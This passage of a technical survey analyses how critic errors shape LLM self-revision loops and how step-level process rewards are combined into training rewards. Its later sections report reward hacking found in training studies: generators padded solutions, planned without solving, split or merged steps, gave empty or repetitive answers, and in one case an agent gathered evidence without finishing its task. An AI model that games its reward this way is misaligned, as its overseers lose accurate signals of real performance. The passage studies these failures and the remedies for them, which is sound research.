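With the hypothetical critic of whole solutions (a = 0.2, b = 0.3) and a generator with k = 0.5 and f = 0.3, each round of revision breaks 10% of the right solutions and repairs 21% of the wrong ones. If the generator starts at 40% accuracy, it gains 12.6 points from repairs and loses 4 to breakage, so it rises to 48.6%. If it starts at 80%, it gains only 4.2 points and loses 8, so it falls to 76.2%.

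If the loop has no stopping rule, the critic keeps judging every solution, including those it approved earlier. Accuracy then tends to the level at which repairs and breakages balance:

(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + a(1 − k)]

In this example, accuracy approaches 0.21 / 0.31, or 68%, wherever the generator starts. A generator that starts at 40% eventually gains 28 points, while one that starts at 80% loses 12. Each round closes 31% of the remaining gap, so after five rounds they are at 63% and 70%.

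*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when a strong model already gets nearly all answers right, breaking a small share of them can cancel the gain from fixing a much larger share of the wrong ones. At 95% initial accuracy, for instance, breaking 2% of the right answers offsets fixing 38% of the wrong ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence and limit. They used only the overall chances that a right answer stays right and that a wrong one becomes right, without separating the critic's errors from the generator's response. They estimated both chances from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. Across eight models and eight datasets, the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. When they set the initial accuracy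 to different values, accuracy still converged to the same level. They call that level an upper bound, which is misleading for a generator whose accuracy starts above it and falls.

They used no separate critic in their test and just asked each model the question again. They also assumed that the two chances stay constant. If a loop repairs the easy errors first, the remaining ones are harder to fix, and a forecast from the first round will be too optimistic. Liu and Meng independently developed another two-state model of repeated self-revision in *Correction and Corruption* (2026) and tested it on several models, including proprietary ones.

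### Stopping at the first approval

Many loops end as soon as the critic approves. Let u be the chance that a solution which is now right leads to a right final answer, and v the same chance for one that is now wrong. With no limit on the number of rounds,

u = (1 − a) + a·k·u + a(1 − k)v

v = (1 − b)f·u + (1 − b)(1 − f)v

The critic may approve a right solution at once, or reject it, after which the generator may preserve or break it. A wrong solution can be corrected only if the critic rejects it, because approval ends the loop. With the same numbers as before, a right solution ends right with probability u = 0.93, and a wrong one with probability v = 0.38. The generator that starts at 80% accuracy now finishes at 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.38, or 82%, and the one that starts at 40% finishes at 60%.

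Stopping once the critic approves a solution protects the stronger generator's accuracy, because most of its right solutions pass on the first reading and are not checked again. But the weaker generator scores 8 points lower than it does with an endless loop, because wrong solutions also pass early and are not revised further. Even with stopping, a generator that starts above about 85% accuracy becomes less accurate.

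The stopping rule also determines which of the critic's errors does more damage. The table shows final accuracy after halving one error rate and leaving the other unchanged.

| Critic | No stopping rule | Stops at approval, starting at 40% | Stops at approval, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 20%, b = 30% | 68% | 60% | 82% |
| a = 10%, b = 30% | 81% | 63% | 85% |
| a = 20%, b = 15% | 72% | 74% | 88% |

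When a revision loop runs a fixed number of rounds, a false approval only delays the repair, because the critic reads the solution again in the next round. A correct solution, however, risks a false rejection in every round. If the loop instead stops at approval, a false approval is final, but a later round may restore a correct solution that was falsely rejected. A developer who can adjust the critic's threshold should therefore usually make it stricter for a loop that stops at approval and more lenient for one that runs a fixed number of rounds.

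In this model, each verdict is independent of the last, which makes the endless loop look better than it would in practice. A critic that approves a flawed argument once will probably approve it again, in which case the extra rounds won't fix the argument.

Better critics raise the limit of the endless loop considerably. With k and f unchanged, the limit would be 95% at Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on GSM8K and MATH solutions (3% false rejections and at most 6% false approvals). The 49% false rejection rate of older critics on hard problems, combined with a 30% false approval rate, gives a limit of 46%.

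### How revision stalls

A step critic that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps passes a correct 20-step solution only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the critic's errors were independent between readings and the generator resubmitted the same text, the solution would pass after about three readings on average. But a generator in a revision loop normally changes something. If revision introduced an error into half of the wrongly rejected solutions (k = 0.5), 32% of correct solutions would become incorrect in each round.

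Suppose each wrong 20-step solution contains one flaw, and the critic approves the flawed step 30% of the time. The critic then approves only 11% of wrong solutions, because when it misses the flaw it often rejects another step. Revision still lowers the generator's accuracy from 80% to 74% if the loop stops at approval, and to 45% if it has no stopping rule. Even these figures overstate the critic's usefulness. If the flaw is in step 10, only about half of the rejections name it as the first error, and the rest send the generator to a sound step or to one after the flaw. The chance of a successful repair, f, would then probably be below 0.3.

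Revision is less likely to succeed if the critic makes the same mistaken objection every time. A sound solution that uses a method the critic misreads may never pass. The generator can keep the method and meet the same objection again, or abandon a correct argument. Starting the critic afresh each round, as Rethlas does, helps against random errors but not systematic ones. The system needs some way to check the objection, such as a numerical test of the disputed formula or a second critic that doesn't make the same mistake.

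Requiring unanimous approval makes stalling more likely. If each of DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 checks wrongly rejected a sound proof 1% of the time, independently of the others, the proof would pass all of them 53% of the time. At 5%, it would pass less than 4% of the time, and most runs would end at the 16-round limit.

*Catch It Where It Happens* checks each step as the generator writes it, so a random false rejection wastes less work. A 20-step solution would still have about one needless rewrite on average, but the controller would delete only one step. A repeated objection does more damage in this setup, because the generator can't get past the disputed step.

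Accuracy can level off even when a loop hasn't stalled. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports diminishing returns in longer chains of correction, and the two-state model predicts them even when the critic never repeats itself. With the numbers above, two thirds of the total change comes in the first three rounds. Developers can tell the cases apart by reading the record of the loop. If solutions are still switching between right and wrong, repairs and breakages have reached a balance. If the critic raises the same objection to the same step every round, the loop has stalled.

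### Comments the generator can't use

A correct verdict may come with a useless comment. For the flawed cosine solution, "step 3 drops a minus sign" identifies the error to fix. "Check the trigonometry" rejects the solution just as correctly, but the generator must then search all four steps and may rework the correct subtraction in step 2. A comment that wrongly places the error in step 4 is worse, because a generator that follows it will change the one identity that needs no correction. Vague and misplaced comments lower f without changing a or b.

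In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) inspected 50 GPT-4o critiques of answers from an online question collection. About 20% contained inaccuracies, including sound steps judged wrong, missed errors and imprecise explanations. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. The team also tried loops in which a model criticised and refined its own answers, and these consistently did worse than answering directly. The model applied inconsistent standards, sometimes overlooking real errors and sometimes objecting to correct solutions. The team also had to raise the randomness of the model's output to stop it repeating itself, and this made the results less stable.

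A more specific comment should help. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write criteria for the particular answer, score the answer against each one, and propose a concrete edit, such as inserting a missing condition before the conclusion. The revised answer scored higher in 73.2% of cases and lower in 6.7%. These figures probably overstate the benefit. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the revisions. It scored each revision on a single criterion, so a higher score doesn't mean that a wrong answer became right. The collection also deliberately included answers of every quality, so many had plenty of room for improvement and relatively few were good answers that a revision could make worse.

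Even detailed and accurate feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will fix its error. *CCTU* (2026) tests models that must use software tools under complex constraints, and tells them which constraints they broke. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%. Extended reasoning helped some models and hurt others, which the paper attributes to models persisting with a wrong approach.

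Stronger generators may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors were more often in logic or in setting up the problem, which a second look is less likely to fix. Its correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising through the third round to 68%. If this pattern is general, a strong generator has more right answers to lose and gains less from each justified objection. *CCTU* suggests the pattern isn't universal, since a frontier model had the best correction rate when the feedback was precise.

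The other danger is a generator that accepts every objection. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how the prompt affects this tendency in Llama3-8B-Instruct. When asked the question again, the model kept 90.9% of its right answers and fixed 29.3% of its wrong ones, averaged over three test sets. A prompt that urged it to look for errors raised the share of wrong answers fixed to 48.7% but cut the share of right answers kept to 67.8%. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered the share fixed to 14.6% and raised the share kept to 96.2%.

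With these averages, the formula for the endless loop gives limits of 76% for the neutral prompt, 60% for the critical one and 79% for the confident one. Asking for more criticism would therefore have made a long loop worse, even though it repaired more errors. Prompts and worked examples mostly improved one ability while weakening the other. The team improved both only by training the model on right and wrong initial answers together, with the correct final answer as the target in each case.

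### Counting repairs and breakages

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that self-correction loops without suitable outside feedback can lower a model's accuracy, according to the summary in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Later measurements show why some models improved and others declined. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 71.0% to 78.1% after one round of self-correction, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8% against 91.7%), but it started above its balance point of about 88%, the accuracy at which a round corrects as many answers as it spoils. Llama started well below its balance point of 84%.

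More recent studies have counted both repairs and breakages for critics and feedback methods of different quality. The table gives each as a share of all problems, so accuracy after revision equals accuracy before revision plus repairs minus breakages, apart from rounding.

| Generator and feedback | Test | Before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained critic | MATH-500 | 74.0% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 72.2% |
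| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepCritic | MATH-500 | 74.0% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained critic, up to five rounds | CodeContests | 7.9% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained critic, up to five rounds | MBPP+ | 77.8% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CTRL critic, up to five rounds | CodeContests | 7.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, CTRL critic, up to five rounds | MBPP+ | 77.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 78.7% |
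| GPT-4o, its own feedback | Game of 24 | 17.4% | 27.6% | 11.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, its own feedback | Game of 24 | 84.7% | 5.1% | 37.8% | 52.0% |

The MATH-500 results come from the DeepCritic study, in which Yang and colleagues had the generator revise only the solutions that the critic rejected. The untrained critic was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the generator. After its feedback, the generator made 3.5% of its correct solutions incorrect and corrected 3.1% of its incorrect ones. On 60 problems from AIME, a much harder competition, feedback from the same critic made no correct solutions incorrect and raised accuracy from 6.7% to 8.3%. That gain is a single problem, but an increase makes sense because only four solutions were correct before revision.

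DeepCritic also helped a much larger generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. Another reasoning model of DeepCritic's size brought the small generator to 80.0%, but it often ignored its instructions and wrote out the correct answer. Its result therefore partly reflects how well it solves problems, and is weaker evidence of whether its criticism was useful.

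*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ways for a model to revise its own work on five tasks. One is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In one of the methods, Self-Refine, the model writes feedback on its answer and then acts on it. On the Game of 24, 11.2% of o3-mini's answers went from wrong to right and another 11.2% went from right to wrong, so its accuracy stayed at 86.7%.

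Revision can also hurt a model that starts with low accuracy. GPT-4o-mini fell from 38.8% to 25.5% on the same game because it changed nearly two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. One checklist-based method took o3-mini from 86.7% to zero, which looks more like a formatting failure than the result of bad criticism.

In Wan and colleagues' own method, the model describes the general problem, its variables and its constraints, then uses this description, rather than a critique, to solve the problem again. This raised DeepSeek-R1's average score over the five tasks from 69% to 72%, while the four feedback methods lowered it to between 45% and 63%. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports consistent gains for the same model from iterative refinement. The result therefore depends on the task and the method, and neither study supports a general conclusion about reasoning models.

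Evidence from outside the model can make revision much more effective. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate reasoning problems into logic programs that a solver can run, then revise those programs. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% without revision to 78.0% with it, and the stronger reasoning models benefited more. The process still sometimes accepts an incorrect program, because a program can run without errors and still misstate the problem.

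### Rewarding a critic for successful revisions

Verdict accuracy alone doesn't show whether a critic will help, so Xie and colleagues trained one on the outcome of the revision. Their method, CTRL, pairs a Qwen2.5-Coder critic with a generator that is a fixed copy of the same model. The generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critique gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares eight critiques of the same program and reinforces those that led to better revisions. The tests are used only to compute the reward, and the critic doesn't see them when developers later use it.

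This reward covers the verdict and the comment together. A critic that correctly rejects a program but gives advice the generator can't use gets no reward. A critic that wrongly objects to a program loses its reward only if the generator then breaks the program, so training may leave harmless false rejections in place. The reward also depends on how this particular generator responds to criticism.

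The intermediate results show that a critic can give better verdicts without giving more useful comments. Before the reward training, the team trained the critic to imitate critiques written by a model that could see the test results. The critic got better at telling passing programs from failing ones, and its F1, averaged over the two groups, rose from 61.2 to 68.6. But after one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, accuracy was 8.4%, the same as with the untrained critic. Revisions guided by the imitating critic fixed more incorrect programs but also broke more correct ones.

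Reward training then raised the F1 score only slightly, to 69.1, while accuracy after one round rose to 11.8%. Repairs increased from 3.5% to 4.7% of all problems, and breakages fell from 3.0% to 0.9%. Most of the gain therefore came without a comparable improvement in the verdicts.

The gains continued over several rounds of revision, although the team had trained the critic on only one. Over five rounds on CodeContests, feedback from the untrained critic led the generator to break 31% of its correct programs, but there were so few of these that accuracy still rose. On the easier MBPP+, the generator broke only 7% of its correct programs, but accuracy fell because it had started with ten times as many. The CTRL critic led to slightly fewer repairs on MBPP+ than the untrained one, but ended with higher accuracy because its feedback broke less than half as many correct programs.

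The trained critic also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, but on MBPP+ by only 0.3 points. Its advice tended to produce larger rewrites than the untrained critic's. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, 16.6% of the revised programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the originals, though accuracy still rose by nearly three points.

### Drawing again instead of revising

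A system can also discard a rejected solution, ignore the comments and draw a new one until the critic approves. If each new solution is right with probability p, the share of approved solutions that are right is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

When 10% of the initial solutions are right, only 23% of the solutions that the hypothetical whole-solution critic approves are right, as in the earlier count of 1,000 solutions. Sampling more solutions produces more approved ones, but the share of them that is right stays the same.

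The critic's approval multiplies the odds that a solution is right by (1 − a)/b, where a is the false rejection rate and b is the false approval rate. Here the multiplier is 2.7. Halving the false approval rate would double it, while halving the false rejection rate would only raise it to 3. For 90% of the approved solutions to be right, the false approval rate would have to fall to about 1%.

The formula applies to each problem separately. Suppose the 10% is an average over a set of problems, and the generator solves half of them 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Drawing until approval then gives a right answer 40% of the time on the first half and always ends in a false approval on the second, so only 20% of the approved answers are right overall.

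Requiring several approvals helps if the critic's errors are independent. If 10% of solutions are right to begin with, 68% of those that receive three independent approvals would be right. With the earlier mix of persuasive and clumsy wrong solutions, only about 30% would be right, because the persuasive ones usually pass all three checks.

If a critic outputs a score, its approval threshold can be made stricter. Suppose a stricter threshold approves only 20% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. The multiplier rises to 10, and 53% of approved solutions are right, although the generator needs about 26 draws for each approval. If the same threshold approves 7.5% of wrong solutions, the multiplier stays at 2.7, and the extra draws do not raise the share of approved solutions that are right. Selection therefore depends heavily on the strict end of the threshold curve. *Refining Over Resampling*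 (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how a critic's imperfections affect such methods, as part of the evidence that errors in the critic's scores can directly change the final choice.

An imperfect critic can also make a majority vote less accurate. In the DeepCritic study, filtering answers with the untrained critic before the vote sometimes did worse than voting without it. Suppose 10 of 20 answers are right and 9 share the same wrong answer. If the critic rejects two of the right answers and approves all nine wrong ones, the wrong answer wins by 9 votes to 8.

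The table compares revision with drawing again, for the hypothetical whole-solution critic and a generator with k = 0.5 and f = 0.3.

| Initial accuracy | Revise, no stopping rule | Revise until approval | Draw again until approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 44% | 23% |
| 40% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| 80% | 68% | 82% | 91% |

The weakest generator does better by revising, because a revision fixes a wrong solution 30% of the time and a fresh attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. For the strongest generator, a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time, so discarding a rejected solution is better than repairing it. Of the two methods that stop at approval, making a fresh attempt is better when initial accuracy is above about a third. In practice the crossover is probably higher, since a strong generator is likely to revise better than assumed here, and fresh attempts can't help on problems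 the generator always gets wrong.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison in a simulation that started at 10% accuracy. The attempts were either independent or formed a chain in which each revised the last, keeping 90% of right solutions and fixing 30% of wrong ones. Such a chain would eventually reach 75% accuracy. A separate classifier then chose among the attempts. With independent attempts, the formula above gives a ceiling of 28% for their stronger classifier if it picks at random among the attempts it accepts. The weaker classifier with good revision could beat the stronger one without revision. With less helpful revision, keeping 70% and fixing 15%, the chain would level off at 33%.

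Bilal and colleagues combine the two approaches without using a separate critic to choose the answer. A model writes eight solutions, criticises and revises each one four times, and takes a majority vote over the final answers. Individual revisions were noisy, but the vote removed many errors that revision had introduced in isolated solutions and kept the improvements that several solutions shared. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0%, compared with 29.6% when a reward model picked the best of eight unrevised solutions. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only from 81.0% to 81.6%.

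The written criticism accounts for little of that improvement. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% when it revised without comments. Revision also used far more computation than the eight single attempts, and the study didn't test a majority vote over as many solutions as the same computation could produce.

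## Turning step verdicts into one reward

A revision loop can act on each step verdict separately, but training usually needs one reward for the whole solution, so developers have to combine the verdicts. The rule they choose determines whether the critic's false rejections or false approvals do more damage, and how a generator can earn more reward without solving more problems.

### Mean, minimum and sum

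The table gives the expected reward for a 20-step solution under three rules. The hypothetical step critic rejects 5% of sound steps and approves 30% of flawed ones, and its errors are assumed to be independent. An approved step counts as 1 and a rejected step as 0.

| Rule | Sound, 20 steps | One flaw, 20 steps | One flaw and 20 needless steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
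| Minimum | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 19.00 | 18.35 | 37.35 |

When the reward is the mean of the step verdicts, one flawed step lowers the expected reward by only 0.03, which is J divided by the number of steps (0.65/20). Wrong verdicts cause more variation than that, since even among sound solutions, false rejections give the score a standard deviation of 0.05. When training compares a sound solution with a flawed one, the sound one scores higher 55% of the time, the two tie 25% of the time, and the flawed one scores higher 20% of the time. Halving the false rejection rate would help about as much as halving the false approval rate.

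The minimum is 1 only if the critic approves every step. It separates the two solutions much better, but 64% of sound solutions get a reward of 0. False rejections now matter more. Halving them would widen the gap between sound and flawed solutions from 25 to 42 percentage points, while halving false approvals would widen it only to 30. The minimum also favours short solutions, which are less likely to receive a false rejection. Multiplying verdicts of 0 and 1 gives the same result as taking the minimum. If a PRM outputs probabilities, the product is lower than the minimum. For example, 20 steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54.

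When the reward is the sum of the step scores, each additional sound step adds 0.95 on average, while a flaw lowers the total by 0.65, so a single needless step more than offsets a flaw. A better critic would not solve this, because even a perfect one would give 1 to every true but useless step.

### Padding, and two ways to stop it

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that generators learned to pad their solutions. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and tested it on MATH. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%, but adding the PRM's score for every step lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and it fell further later in training.

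When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", then continued with single words and an emoji. The process reward model (PRM) scored the early steps above 0.9 and the later ones as low as 0.12. Because even the low scores were positive, each extra step added to the solution's total reward, which reached 146, compared with the 5 given for a right answer in the main experiments.

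One remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each PRM score r and removes anything above zero:

min(r − η, 0)

A step can then lower the reward but never raise it, so padding a solution no longer helps. However, each sound step now carries a small risk of lowering the reward through a false rejection. With verdicts of 0 and 1 and a threshold of 1, the hypothetical step critic would subtract an average of 0.05 for each sound step, which again favours short solutions.

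The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets no Delta reward because the outcome check covers it. Suppose the first four of five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. In this setup, PPO credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, so the third step gets −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3, its own score. The generator can't change a step's total by adding more steps after it.

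With both remedies, accuracy was 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the answer reward alone. The remedies prevented the damage, but step scores then added less than a percentage point. Training a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with both remedies raised its accuracy only from 83.30% to 83.38%.

Other designs penalise padding directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) has the PRM flag circular reasoning and deducts 0.3 if the solution loops without reaching the right answer. *SCOPE-RL* measures the share of steps with each kind of fault rather than the number. It multiplies a score for useful steps by a factor for each kind of fault and by another factor that falls slowly as the number of steps grows. The factors are bounded so that one kind of fault can't reduce the reward to zero.

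### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing step scores is the main reason generators exploit PRMs in training. Their method, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. The table applies both rules to the cosine solution, using invented PRM scores in which negative means wrong.

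| Step | PRM score | Sum of scores from here on | PURE's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 (drops the minus sign) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Summing the step scores gives even the flawed step positive credit, and the opening steps get the most. PURE penalises the flawed step and the two sound steps before it, much as a wrong final answer would. A single false rejection in a sound solution can therefore penalise every step before it.

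PURE multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T = 0.1, and then sums the results as usual. This gives the lowest score nearly all the weight and requires little new code.

Summed rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapse at step 25, while PURE remained stable for over 200 steps. PURE's best version scored about as well with only the PRM as with only an outcome check, and with the PRM it needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The paper reports five-test averages of 49.3% for the PRM and 48.3% for the outcome check, although the PRM's five published scores also average 48.3%.

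Combining the PRM with outcome checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a test with 40 problems. On the other four tests, the combination led the outcome check by less than a point. The evidence is stronger for the other two models, where the combination led by more than three points even without AMC23. These scores all come from the best saved version of each model, so they do not reflect damage later in training.

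Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their generators exploited the PRM. When the step rewards were summed, a generator learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, it wrote seven steps listing identities to apply and never worked out the value.

Another generator learned to write everything as one step after the team subtracted an average reward per step, which penalised solutions with more steps. The generator stopped using the blank lines that separate steps, so the PRM counted only one.

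When the process reward model (PRM) was the only source of reward, the model trained with PURE eventually produced empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores only the text so far, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. False rejections can favor such answers even more, because a harmless one-step reply contains only one step that the critic could wrongly reject.

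Outcome checks on some problems prevented the empty answers, but not every collapse. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-7B, the team kept those checks and doubled the PRM rewards. At step 361, long, highly repetitive answers began to pass the outcome check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Marking these answers as wrong did not help much, because the generator learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition test missed.

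### Splitting and merging steps

Averaging step verdicts removes the unlimited reward for padding, but a generator can still change the average by changing what counts as a step. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a critic that explains and judges each step before giving a final verdict. It compared several rewards by average accuracy on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

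Using only the final verdict as the reward gave 41.1%. The worst-performing version based 60% of the reward on the final verdict and 40% on the share of approved steps. The generator learned to split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later.

GRPO can turn the small extra reward for splitting a solution into more steps into a large advantage, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the critic rejects every solution in a group, along with one step in each. The step term is then worth 0.379 for a solution with 19 steps and 0.390 for one with 39. If half the solutions have 19 steps and half have 39, the long ones get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same as right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group.

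Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps and gave the result 20% of the weight. With no penalty to prevent it, the generator put the whole solution into a single step, which earned the full reward of 1 instead of a fraction. This version reached 41.2%.

The best version, Selective Advantage, reached 44.0%. It bases the advantage on the final verdict, then reinforces only the approved steps when the advantage is positive and discourages only the rejected steps when it is negative. In a failed 20-step solution with one flaw, using the hypothetical step critic would discourage on average about one of the 19 sound steps instead of all of them, but would leave the flaw untouched 30% of the time. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this method also led to splitting. As solutions grew longer, the critic found few of their errors, so its step verdicts filtered out very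 little.

Selective Advantage's three-point lead may be partly chance, since each AIME competition has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs often have an advantage in choosing among solutions or guiding a search, but that their advantage in training is less clear.

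### Adding or multiplying an outcome reward

Adding an outcome reward to the step rewards gives the generator an incentive to reach the right answer, but whether that incentive is strong enough depends on how much reward it can get in other ways. A reward of 5 for a right answer, for example, could not outweigh a reward of 146 for padding.

Even when step rewards are bounded, an agent can pursue them at the expense of the outcome. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent whose process reward kept rising after training update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent continued to gather evidence with its tools but often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem. With this change, the agent scored 0.568 on the first three types of task, compared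 with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone.

Giving the step reward a small fixed weight doesn't reduce the effect of false approvals on problems the generator can't solve. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that GRPO cancels the weight in any group where no answer earns the main reward. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong and the step critic approves two of them, those two get an advantage of 1.73 whether the step reward is worth 1 or 0.01, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the weight.

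A high weight can also do harm without any obvious decline in the step credits. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that accuracy fell at high weights even though the credits' agreement with a reference stayed above 0.96. The paper suggests that the cause may lie in how training combines and applies the credits. It also tested a gate for credits that conflict with the outcome and found a gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 2.1, so the gate may have had no effect.

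Added step rewards have worked better where the process is valuable in itself. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for consulting the right specialist agents as well as for the outcome. In one setting, the model's accuracy at choosing agents reached 45.5%, compared with 8.2% after training on outcomes alone. Its final decisions were more accurate than with outcome-only training in four of six settings.

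Multiplying the step reward by the answer reward keeps good-looking steps from making up for a wrong answer. In *StructReward* (2026), a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for correct formatting. A right answer earns another 0.25, plus up to about 0.86 for its steps. False approvals can then do harm only when flawed reasoning reaches a right answer, but false rejections still reduce the reward for sound solutions.

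With rewards of 0 and 1, multiplying the main reward by an extra term is the same as counting that term only when the main reward is 1, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows for rewards that control length. A group of wrong answers therefore receives no useful step rewards. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), web agents that earned a separate reward for each step kept filling in fields and never submitted the form, but making those rewards conditional on success left an untrained agent with nothing to learn from.

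### Consulting the step critic only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) takes the opposite approach. It uses only the outcome check when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong. All-wrong groups are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward on 45.6% of MATH problems, and after one pass of ordinary GRPO the figure was still 39.9%. On the harder DAPO-MATH collection, the figure fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

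For these groups, VeriGate gives each step a value c, the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end. It then calculates an advantage for each step:

(c − group mean of c) / group standard deviation of c

The table compares models that the team trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average covers six mathematics tests.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
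| Outcome check only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Outcome check, with the PRM product if all answers fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 67.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Using the PRM as the whole reward led to 31.2% on GSM8K, compared with 71.1% for the outcome check. Gupta and Joshi list this result as a collapse, but it did not recur at 7 billion parameters, where the two rewards led to 92.0% and 92.3%. VeriGate's gate, which limits the PRM to failed groups, seems to matter more than how the system combines the scores, because even the PRM product did no harm with the gate in place.

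VeriGate raised the average score by a modest 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 points for the larger one. About two thirds of the small model's gain came from a single test, AMC. The gains of about 20% and 12% that Agrawal and colleagues report are relative to the original scores.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's advantages stay the same if a habit of the generator shifts or rescales every c in the group equally. Padding can still be rewarded, though, because c is a sum of step scores. Suppose two wrong answers have four and eight steps, all scoring 0.9. The first step has a c of 3.6 in the short answer and 7.2 in the long one, compared with a group mean of 3.45. Training would strongly reinforce the opening of the longer answer, even though its steps are no better.

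The gate also relies on the critic where it is likely to be weakest. The PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less so on OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH, where many right answers got low scores. On problems that the small model had failed, the generator trained on the PRM product scored 0.51 according to that PRM but 0.03 according to a different one. The generator trained with VeriGate scored 0.20 and 0.14, so it exploited the PRM less. But the true reward was only about 0.02 for both, so neither learned to solve many of these problems.

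### Credit for partial progress

The strongest case for step rewards also comes from problems on which every answer fails, because an outcome check gives the same score to an answer that needed one more step and an answer that got nothing right.

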